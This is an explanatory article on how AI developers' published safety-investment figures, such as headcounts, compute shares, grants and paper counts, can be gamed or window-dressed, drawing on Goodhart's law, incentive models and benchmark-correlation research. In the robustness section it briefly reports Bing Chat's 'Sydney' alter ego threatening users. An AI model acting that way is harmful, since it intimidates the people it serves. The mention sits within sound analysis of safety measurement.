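# Gaming and window-dressing of AI developers' published safety investment figures

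## Which figures on safety investment are published, and who acts on them?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often cite safety investment metrics, which are figures for the researchers, money, compute or research output, such as papers, that they devote to safety. Compute is the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. These metrics matter most at frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

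Almost all of these figures are input measures, which count resources. Outsiders rely on them because outcome measures, which would record whether the systems became safer, are far harder to produce. If a high figure attracts customers or deters a regulator from acting, a developer can benefit from raising it without making its systems any safer. This is called gaming, which means changing behaviour or reporting to improve a figure without a matching improvement in what the figure represents.

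### The kinds of figure

The simplest figure is the number of staff who do safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. This research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its designers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities.

The safety sums that AI developers announce tend to be grants to outside groups rather than internal spending on salaries and equipment. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, has announced an initial $25 billion for curing disease and what it calls AI resilience. Without a split between the two, nobody outside can tell how much of that money is for safety.

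Shares of compute are easy to misread. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards in August 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. That percentage is relative to the monitored work alone, so it does not mean that a fifth of OpenAI's compute goes to safety. If the monitoring covered a tenth of the company's computing, it would add 2 percent to the total.

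Research output is the figure that outsiders can count for themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, lists 46 safety papers since 2023 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, 9 for Meta and none for xAI.

### Four choices behind every share

A developer with 4,000 staff might have 1,000 researchers, 120 of whom work on safety full time. Those 120 would make up 3 percent of the staff and 12 percent of the researchers. Both figures are true, but the company's recruiters and its critics will probably quote different ones.

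Calculating a share requires deciding what to count as well as which denominator to use. For its paper tally, the institute included work "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse" and excluded papers on hallucination (a model's confident errors of fact). A company that counted its hallucination papers would report a higher total without having written anything new. Companies also use the word "safety" broadly. OpenAI's *Safety* news heading covers both a way to track and stop AI workloads and a community safety report with new protections for teenagers.

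The denominator is even more ambiguous for compute than for staff. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. A safety programme with 5 percent of all the compute would therefore have about 10 percent of the research compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also notes that Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and SpaceXAI typically get their compute by allocation from a parent company. For these laboratories, "five percent of our compute" could refer to the laboratory's allocation or to everything the parent owns.

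Safety investment figures also depend on the period they cover. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If a safety team had received a tenth of the 2023 capacity and kept the same number of chips, its share would have fallen to 2.7 percent in 2024 and 0.6 percent in 2025. The statement that the team "received 10 percent" would still be true of 2023. Paper counts also vary with the dates chosen. In the institute's tally, Google DeepMind leads Anthropic by 13 to 7 for 2023, while Anthropic leads by 20 to 9 for 2025.

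An outsider's count of safety research is not automatically better than a developer's own. For *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work concerned safety. In this count, the safety share of Anthropic's output fell markedly while OpenAI's rose. Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the collection had missed. Finke agreed that a second version should include them.

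Another reader objected that developers do not publish most of their work on making language models more capable, so the published record is missing much of the denominator for the safety share. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share for reasons unrelated to safety. On this view, better collection of published work could not resolve the problem, and only internal data could settle the question. Finke had already called the result an accurate measurement with a doubtful connection to the thing of interest, which seems about right.

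### Who acts on the figures

Five groups have reason to care about these figures, and each has something a developer wants. Among them, customers can sign a contract with the developer or with a competitor. Investors can supply or withhold capital, and Anthropic has now given them a share prospectus. Legislators can demand answers, as US senators did in 2024 when they asked OpenAI about its compute for safety, and they can make voluntary disclosure mandatory.

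Researchers can decline a job offer or leave. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on safety researchers who publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week and warned about the risks. When a researcher resigns this way, the developer loses both the researcher and some credibility with the next one it tries to hire.

Graders can influence AI developers by affecting their reputations. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, an Axios article, quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, as saying that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark is assessing his own institute's influence, so his claim deserves some discount, but he could point out in support that more than half of the companies now answer the survey, whereas few took an interest at first.

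Developers may soon do some of the grading themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could define what counts as safety spending, possibly in a way that favors its founders.

### A public grade: the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

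The Summer 2026 edition of the institute's index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. They weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

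None of the 37 indicators measures staff, budget or compute, though two come close. One is the paper count, which the institute justifies partly by saying that a company's safety research "reflects a meaningful investment" in dealing with the risks. The other covers support for outside researchers, such as mentoring, grants and access to models. A developer could look better on the first by publishing more papers with the same staff, but it would gain nothing directly on either by doubling its safety staff and publishing nothing about it.

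The institute explains that companies control what they disclose, and that it chose indicators where the public evidence allowed a comparison. It cannot check individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Others have objected to its perspective. Axios points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, complains that the method penalises developers who release their models openly. These objections bear on the grades but do little to undermine the tallies and survey answers behind them, which readers can inspect for themselves.

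### What the developers disclose

The survey is the closest thing to a direct test of what developers will say about their safety resources. The institute asked companies for the name and mission of each technical safety team and the approximate number of full-time technical staff. It gave examples of research topics that qualify, asked companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and told them to count each person once, by primary team. The table shows how five frontier developers responded, alongside the institute's findings on funding for outside research.

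| Developer | Answer on safety staff | Funding for outside safety research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two leaders and eight subteams or projects; no number | $7.5 million to the Alignment Project; small grants of model access |
| Anthropic | Four teams "and more"; no number | Funded fellowships and model access; no total |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | A fund of $5–15 million a year, with a link to a third-party site |
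| Meta | Two teams; no number | No dedicated programme found |
| xAI | Did not return the survey | No dedicated programme found |

Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer outside this group, gave a number. It reported "10+" technical staff and described that team's mission as immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around a model's restrictions. The figure therefore does not cover the longer-term research most people mean when they ask how many safety researchers a company employs.

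Even answers that contain no figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese as the leaders of its safety work. Heidecke left in July 2026, and the company then put its safety teams under Glaese, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

On its Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic describes in detail its risk reports, outside testing, channels for staff complaints and much else, but gives no safety headcount, safety budget or share of compute. The page does include large sums: $200 million for a partnership with the Gates Foundation, $150 million for a fellowship programme that places people in non-profits, and $200 million for research on AI's economic effects. Anthropic lists these under societal and economic impact and does not present them as safety spending, but a reader who skimmed the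 page could mistake the combined $550 million for it.

None of the five gave a number for its safety staff when asked, and none offered a definition of its own that would let an outsider count them. Lists of team names help a little, but they do not show where one team's work stops or whether a person who spends one day a week on safety should be counted.

There may be dull reasons for the silence. Teams overlap, and a headcount is useful to competitors. A lack of internal data is a less convincing explanation, at least at OpenAI, which reported in September 2026 that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, a figure that Constantin (2026) gives in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. A company that can work this out can presumably count its safety researchers. (The same figure hints that headcounts will become a poorer guide to effort as agents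 take over more of the work.)

Outsiders partly fill the gap with their own estimates. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* provides data on the developers' staff and compute, along with a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some outsiders now also have inside access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The stated subjects do not include budgets or staffing.

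### From honest error to false statement

Figures can mislead for several reasons, some more blameworthy than others. Finke's count left out blog posts through an honest error. Nobody gained from it, and a reader's comment was enough to expose it. Even if the 20 percent monitoring figure is accurate, it becomes ambiguous and can mislead readers when the words "of what it covers" are left out.

Window-dressing means choosing what to show, or when to measure, so that a figure looks better than it usually would. Suppose the invented developer moves 30 of its other researchers into the safety group for the week of its annual count and then moves them back. It can report 150 safety researchers, or 15 percent of its research staff, which is correct on the day of the count.

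Gaming is a wider category than window-dressing, and it can involve lasting changes in what people do. A developer might tell its safety researchers to split each long paper into three short ones. The papers would all be real, but the split would triple the developer's paper count without adding to what anyone knows. A false statement is simpler, such as the developer saying it has 200 safety researchers when it has 120.

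A jump from 12 to 15 percent might reflect 30 new hires, a wider definition, a well-timed transfer or a made-up figure, and outsiders can't tell which from the percentage alone. A flattering number is therefore not evidence of bad intent. Showing intent takes something more, such as an internal message, a definition that changed just before a deadline, or testimony from someone who was there.

Claims about developers' figures need sorting by the evidence behind them. A claim is documented when a public record, a company's own statement or data open to inspection establishes it. For example, it is documented that OpenAI answered a question about staff numbers without giving a number. A claim is alleged when somebody in a position to know has made it but nothing independent confirms it. For example, Finke passes on reports from unnamed safety researchers at Google DeepMind who say they find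 it harder to get resources or permission to publish. The reports may well be right, but they are second-hand.

The last grade is "possible", which means that the incentive exists and the method would work, but nobody has shown that anyone used it. The claim that a frontier developer has split up its papers to rank higher in the institute's index gets this grade.

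## Why does a measure become less reliable once it is rewarded?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people gain or lose depending on its value. It is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968 and encountered the problem there.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1970 the Bank of England published Goodhart's estimates of how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971. If demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could rely on rates alone.

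In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relationship for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, broke down within a couple of years. He attributes much of the breakdown to the change of rules, though critics blamed lax policy. Once the controls ended, banks competed for deposits by offering much higher interest, and some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. The relationship for a narrower measure of money remained stable. Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries at about that time, and almost always most severely for the measure the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

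Goodhart turned this observation into a "jocular footnote" for a conference in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, wrote in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. The second effect may matter more for safety investment. A misleading headcount is a nuisance, but a company that rearranges its research to improve its headcount could end up with less safe systems.

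According to Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, Campbell seems to have written about this problem before Goodhart, but the two men were describing different things. Campbell saw people exploiting a number, while Goodhart saw an inference fail because the rules had changed. The British banks in Goodhart's example wanted deposits and had no particular interest in the money statistics.

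The best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open research, traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined the growth of audit in British universities. Her version drops the "tend to" of the earlier wording. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a measure can lose some accuracy as a target and still be worth having.

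### Four ways for a figure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures by cause. They imagine a regulator who cares about some goal, can observe only a proxy for it, and favours whatever scores above a threshold on the proxy. With safety investment, the goal might be useful safety work, and the proxy might be the share of its researchers that a developer reports as working on safety. The "regulator" could also be a customer or an index.

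Regressional failure can happen without any cheating, because it requires only random error in the reports. If each report equals the true value plus some error, picking the highest report partly selects for a large error. Suppose that developers report an average of 8 percent of their researchers working on safety, that true shares and counting errors both follow bell curves, and that the errors vary as widely as the true shares. The best guess for the true share of a developer that reports 16 percent is then 12 percent.

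*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the same effect with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It treats this as the easiest kind of failure to correct, by applying Bayes' rule, which here means discounting high reports. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable. Both views seem right, because discounting corrects estimates on average but can't identify the developers whose errors happened to be large.

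How much to discount a rewarded measure depends on how often it is very far from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, and that the law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, meaning huge gaps are less rare. Safety figures probably have long tails, because each developer picks its own definition. If the example developer puts 12 percent of its researchers on safety and a competitor reports 60 percent, the competitor is more likely to be using a broader definition than making five times the effort.

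A relationship can also hold over the usual range but fail outside it, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. In a company where 5 to 15 percent of researchers work on safety, adding a few more may well increase findings proportionally. If the example developer went from 12 to 50 percent in a year, the 380 newcomers would share the same few experienced leaders and, unless it grew too, the same compute, so the old ratio of findings to staff would predict their output poorly.

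Causal failure comes from the regulator's own intervention. Suppose that cautious managers tend both to hire safety researchers and to hold back doubtful releases. Outsiders would notice that companies with more safety staff have fewer accidents, and a legislature might then require every developer to keep 10 percent of its researchers on safety. Reckless developers would comply without becoming more cautious, so the size of a developer's safety staff would become a less reliable sign of its caution.

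All of this could happen to a developer that never tried to look good, but adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. That party may anticipate which measure the regulator will use. For example, a developer that knows a funder counts safety papers can favour qualifying projects that also help sell its products. The funder then unintentionally selects for commercial research.

The regulator may also create the problem by rewarding the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the supposed case in which British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their formal version, the agent changes a cause of the measure that the regulator had assumed was constant. The definition of "safety researcher" is one such cause. Comparing this year's headcount with last year's assumes that the definition has not changed,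 but a developer that gains from a higher headcount has a reason to change it.

Comparisons between competitors add to the pressure to game a measure. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes a firm, Beta Corp., whose workers gamed a score called TechMetric even though their salaries and bonuses came from sales and a high score brought them little except freedom from scrutiny. Managers praised rising scores and even sent low scorers to learn from colleagues who were gaming heavily. Because the scores were relative, a worker who didn't game them could fall in the ranking without performing any worse. AI developers are in much the same position when an index or a large customer compares them.

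### Tasks that outsiders cannot see

A reward can also draw effort away from work it doesn't cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models how this happens when an employer wants a worker to do several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The worker divides effort among the tasks and alone bears the burden of it. The employer sees a noisy signal of the measurable tasks and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the signal.

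In the main version of the model, the burden on the worker depends on total effort, so an extra hour on one task makes the next hour on any other more burdensome. A bigger bonus for one task therefore leads the worker to put less effort into the others. For example, a teacher paid by test results may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme example is a builder remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the care that goes into it, and without any care the job is worthless. They prove that the best contract for this case in their model has no bonus for punctuality. A builder on a fixed wage keeps working until the work stops being agreeable, and is willing to split the hours as the owner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on finishing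 on time pay better than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends no time on care.

The result depends on the assumptions that people will do some work without a bonus and that hours are interchangeable between tasks. If doing one task makes the other easier, the result weakens or reverses, because a bonus for the visible task then also increases work on the invisible one.

Both cases could arise at a frontier developer. A published test for dangerous capabilities is visible, while persuading a product team to postpone a launch usually is not. If the same researchers do both, a reward for publications could take time from launch reviews. The reward could also help those reviews if the published tests give reviewers better tools. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer does best to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. At a developer, that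 would mean having launch reviewers whose careers do not depend on papers.

The comparison is a loose one. Outsiders do not write a developer's contract, and customers, investors and legislators all reward somewhat different things.

### A small model of real and relabeled work

Some simple algebra shows how far a reported figure can run ahead of the work behind it. Let s be the amount of real safety work that a developer does, and r the amount of other work that it relabels as safety. Outsiders see only the sum, s + r. The developer chooses both amounts to maximise its payoff:

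(b + v)s + br − s²/2 − r²/(2k)

Here b is the outside reward for each reported unit, such as goodwill or sales, v is the value the developer itself places on a unit of real safety work, and k is how easy relabeling is. The last two terms are costs, which rise faster as the amounts of real work and relabeling grow. Real work gets more expensive because the developer does the cheapest projects first. Relabeling gets harder because the borderline cases run out, and the remaining ones are harder to pass off as safety.

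The developer increases each kind of work until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. Another unit of real work brings in b + v and costs s, so s = b + v. Another relabeled unit brings in b and costs r/k, so r = kb. The reported total is therefore s + r = v + (1 + k)b.

Take v = 1 and k = 4. With no outside reward (b = 0), the developer does one unit of real work, relabels nothing and reports 1. If b rises to 1, the developer does two units of real work, relabels four and reports 6. The reward has doubled real safety work, but the reported figure has grown sixfold, and only one of the five extra units is real. In general, the real share of a reported gain is 1/(1 + k), whatever the size of the reward.

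Now suppose that outside checks make relabeling harder and lower k to 1. The developer still does two units of real work, but it relabels only one and reports 3. Someone who saw the figure fall from 6 to 3 might well conclude that the developer had halved its safety work. The developer's payoff also drops, from 4 to 2.5, so it has a reason to resist the checks even though they leave its safety work unchanged.

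Reported figures can rank developers in the wrong order. A second developer might care more about safety (v = 2) and find relabeling hard (k = 0.5). With b = 1, it does three units of real work, relabels half a unit and reports 3.5. This is less than the first developer's unchecked report of 6, even though the second developer does 50% more real work. Outsiders could correct for this only if they knew k for each company.

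In a much more detailed model, rewards can also increase real work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Errors like unqualified legal advice cost those firms money, so a safer model is worth more to them. The supplier recovers part of that value in the fees it negotiates, even if its own reputation never suffers. It may still invest too little, because it does not capture the whole benefit. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also has no published figure for anyone to inflate (k is zero, in the terms used above), because the rewards depend on accidents that cost customers money.

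### What happens when effort is limited

So far, the model has allowed the developer to do more of everything at once. In practice, experienced safety researchers are scarce, and some of their work goes unreported. Call the amount of this unreported work u. Suppose the developer values it at v per unit, like other real safety work, and that it costs u²/2 and earns no outside reward. Suppose also that all three kinds of work draw on one pool of effort, so s + r + u cannot exceed a limit T.

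If the pool is large, the developer sets u = v, and the outside reward makes no difference to it. In total the developer wants to spend 2v + (1 + k)b units of effort. Unreported work falls as soon as that amount exceeds T. Effort then has a scarcity price, p, which every kind of work has to cover:

s = b + v − p, u = v − p, r = k(b − p)

When the developer does some of each kind, as in the cases below, setting the sum of these equal to T gives p = (2v + (1 + k)b − T)/(2 + k). The table uses v = 1.

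| Case | Reported real work (s) | Relabeled work (r) | Unreported real work (u) | Published figure (s + r) | All real work (s + u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward, pool of 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward of 1, easy relabeling (k = 4), pool of 7 or more | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Reward of 1, easy relabeling (k = 4), pool of 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Reward of 1, harder relabeling (k = 1), pool of 3 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

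With a pool of 3 and easy relabeling, the published figure rises from 1 to 2.67 while total real safety work falls from 2 to 1.67. Campbell's second clause warns of this outcome. Besides making the figure more accurate, checks now free effort for real work by making relabeling less attractive. Total real work then rises to 2.33, more than the developer did before anyone rewarded the figure.

The assumption that a relabeled unit takes as much effort as a real one is pessimistic, since renaming a team takes an afternoon. If relabeling took no effort, the reward would not reduce unreported work with a pool of 3 units. With a pool of 2, half a unit would move from unreported to reported work and the total would stay at 2. The damage therefore depends on how busy the safety staff already are and how much of their time goes into making other work look like safety. Hiring can enlarge the pool, though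 probably not in time for the next index.

### When a rewarded measure stays useful

The algebra suggests two conditions for rewarding a figure safely. Relabeling must be hard compared with doing the work, which fixed definitions and outside audits can help ensure. People who do unreported safety work must also have enough time for it, or have jobs that the reward does not affect. Moderate targets are also safer than extreme ones because they keep developers within the range where the figure was originally informative.

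People also have to agree on what the figure is for. Manheim observes that a committee whose members want different things may find no measure that tracks all of their goals, and that some measures serve only to justify the status quo. People can mean different things by "safety". A customer may care about whether a chatbot insults people, while a legislator may care about whether it helps someone make biological weapons, and a single headcount is unlikely to inform both of them well. Using several measures can help, as can keeping the exact formula secret until afterwards, but Manheim warns that secrecy reduces fairness and transparency.

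Rewards also depend on reliable information. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates self-interested AI creators and users, with media coverage of misdeeds that could damage a creator's reputation. Coverage could push creators towards safe products, but it failed when the information was too unreliable, or when following the media or making products safe cost too much. Because the populations were artificial, the result shows that reputation can work in principle but is weak evidence of how strongly it affects any actual company.

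A reasonable objection to this suspicion of flattering figures is that public claims can later bind those who make them. Employees, journalists and legislators can hold a company to a number it has published. In 2024, US senators could press OpenAI about its compute for safety because the company had publicly named a share. On this view, even an inflated claim may do some good, and outsiders who punish every doubtful figure will mostly teach developers not to publish any.

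The small model, without the effort limit, partly supports the objection. Suppose the first developer has claimed 6 units, the outside reward then disappears, and the developer suffers an embarrassment penalty of 1 for each unit it falls short of 6 the following year. It will do two units of real work instead of going back to one. If critics hold it to a strict definition, they will see that it is four units short. If it can still relabel as easily as before, it will add four relabeled units, report exactly 6, and appear to have kept its word.

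## Where does safety research end and capability research begin?

Relabeling is easiest when a project serves two purposes. Capability research aims to make AI systems do more or perform better, and much safety research has that effect too. A developer can truthfully count such a project as safety research, and a critic may also be right to call it product development.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one dealt with improving human feedback, 19 with interpretability and 10 with robustness. These three areas, which all have at least some commercial use, account for three quarters of the papers. The study acknowledges that there is "no clear boundary" between safety and capability work.

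No authoritative definition separates safety research from capability research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, used a deliberately broad definition of safety research in *Still a drop in the bucket* and counted about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023.

### Work that helps both safety and the product

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would score well. Researchers first developed RLHF for safety, and it makes chatbots less likely to insult users or advise them on committing crimes. It also makes them much more useful products, because a model trained only to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it. Delaney and colleagues consider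 this usefulness the largest benefit to the company.

Human feedback stops working when people can't judge the answers, for example when a model writes more code than anyone can read. In automated oversight, also called scalable oversight, AI systems do part of the judging. A model might check answers against a written list of principles, or two models might argue while a person decides which is right. If these methods work, people could supervise systems more capable than they are. The methods also save money on human raters and help a developer train models on harder tasks.

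Interpretability research could reveal that a model is deceiving its users or has a dangerous ability that tests missed. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found patterns in one of the company's models that corresponded to ideas such as deception and unsafe code, and they changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. They acknowledged that a safety benefit was only plausible. The commercial gain is also indirect. Engineers who understand why a model works can design better ones, and impressive papers attract technical recruits.

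A robust system keeps working acceptably on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. It is harder to trick into helping with a biological weapon. It is also easier to sell for use in driverless cars or surgical robots, and less likely to embarrass its owner, as Microsoft's Bing Chat did when an alter ego called Sydney threatened users. Robustness can lower peak performance by making a system more cautious. Companies may also keep robustness research secret to avoid helping attackers, in which case counting papers understates how much of it they do.

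Even tests for dangerous capabilities can add to capability. To find out what harm an agent could do on the internet, testers may first have to build tools that make it better at using the internet.

### How "safetywashing" got its name

Safetywashing means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it adds little or nothing to safety. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the word on the forum LessWrong by analogy with greenwashing. Scholl's example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in California and has advertised on television at a cost of many millions. (Scholl warned that the claim came from a book hostile to Chevron and might be misleading.)

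Scholl's AI example was a new company that planned to train models to use every API, an interface through which one program can control another. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence", partly because it would collect feedback about people's preferences. Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but knew only what was on the company's website.

The word may be older. A commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018 among people working on AI ethics, mostly on Twitter, but Scholl had searched for earlier uses and found little.

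Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, suggested a remedy in the comments. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire explaining how their paper reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). Another reader compared this to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline. The reader quoted a completed questionnaire whose reasoning was general enough to fit almost any AI paper, and feared that the forms would produce more safetywashing. One of Hendrycks's staff replied that a written claim at least gives critics something definite to attack, whereas a researcher talking to funders can adjust the story to the audience. Both points seem right. A questionnaire probably helps only if somebody with influence over funding reads the answers sceptically.

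*Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the term "safety-washing" to whole companies, which might choose whichever approach to safety suits them or publicise a safety team while giving it little power. The post warned that a company that can win approval with a safety label has less reason to do the safety work.

The main objection in the comments was that nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, whereas outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, so "safety-washing" could become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view. The post had treated making AI unbiased and inoffensive as separate from safety, and the commenter replied that people who prevent present-day harm are literally making AI safer. The post's author agreed but still wanted to distinguish a team that studies bias to learn how to control models from one that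 studies it because the harder problems seem too difficult. Both liked the more specific term "existential safety".

The objection is a good answer to accusations of bad faith, but a weaker one to a request that developers say which kind of safety they mean. However, some people disagree too much about what safety work is to agree on any count. One reader of Finke's count of developers' publications said that none of these companies does any safety work that could prevent human extinction, which would make every developer's safety share zero.

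### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, measure anything different from general ability. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, shares its title with Scholl's post. It applies the term to any technique that people mistake for safety research although it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other properties, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

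The researchers first gave each model a capability score. They took 26 chat models, all now long out of date, and collected their results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test so that the average was 0 and the spread was the same. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, then:

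capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This single number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the models' results. It ranged from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The researchers called anything below 0.4 low. They did the same with training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the models. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

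In the table, higher scores always mean safer behaviour. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by a language model | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.822 | 0.816 |
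| MACHIAVELLI | Conduct in text-based games | −0.499 | −0.316 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 | −0.668 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −0.373 | −0.175 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Bias | 0.285 | 0.028 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 0.777 | 0.772 |
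| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight research | 0.888 | 0.916 |
| ANLI | Robustness to tricky sentences | 0.815 | 0.861 |
| AdvGLUE | Robustness to altered text | 0.655 | 0.692 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Robustness to stronger alterations | 0.458 | 0.485 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts written by people | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| TAP | Resistance to prompts written by a model | −0.428 | −0.225 |
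| GCG | Resistance to automatically optimised text | −0.284 | −0.092 |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.860 | −0.857 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, and the name of a research area did not reliably predict which ones would. Scores on older robustness tests mostly correlated with general ability, but resistance to jailbreaks did not. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they were also more sycophantic and knew more about weapons. A general improvement in ability can therefore raise some safety scores while increasing the risk of misuse.

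The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. A well-calibrated model that claims 70 percent confidence is right 70 percent of the time. Suppose that a model makes yes-or-no predictions with confidence c and that a share P of them come true. Its average Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is:

(P − c)² + P(1 − P)

In the Brier score, only the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, (P − c)², is calibration error. A model with 90 percent confidence and 90 percent accuracy scores 0.09, while one with 60 percent confidence and 60 percent accuracy scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better (lower) score. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 for a measure of calibration error alone.

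Ren and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had reported scores from an unsuitable benchmark as a safety measure. The benchmark, BBQ, includes questions with enough context to have a clear answer, which its creators meant as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind reported scores on the clear questions, but those scores had a correlation of 0.768 with capability. The measure was misleading, but its use does not show that anyone at the company meant to mislead.

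A better score on an output measure of safety may only reflect a bigger model. The example developer could move all 120 of its safety researchers to product work, train a larger model and still announce progress on TruthfulQA.

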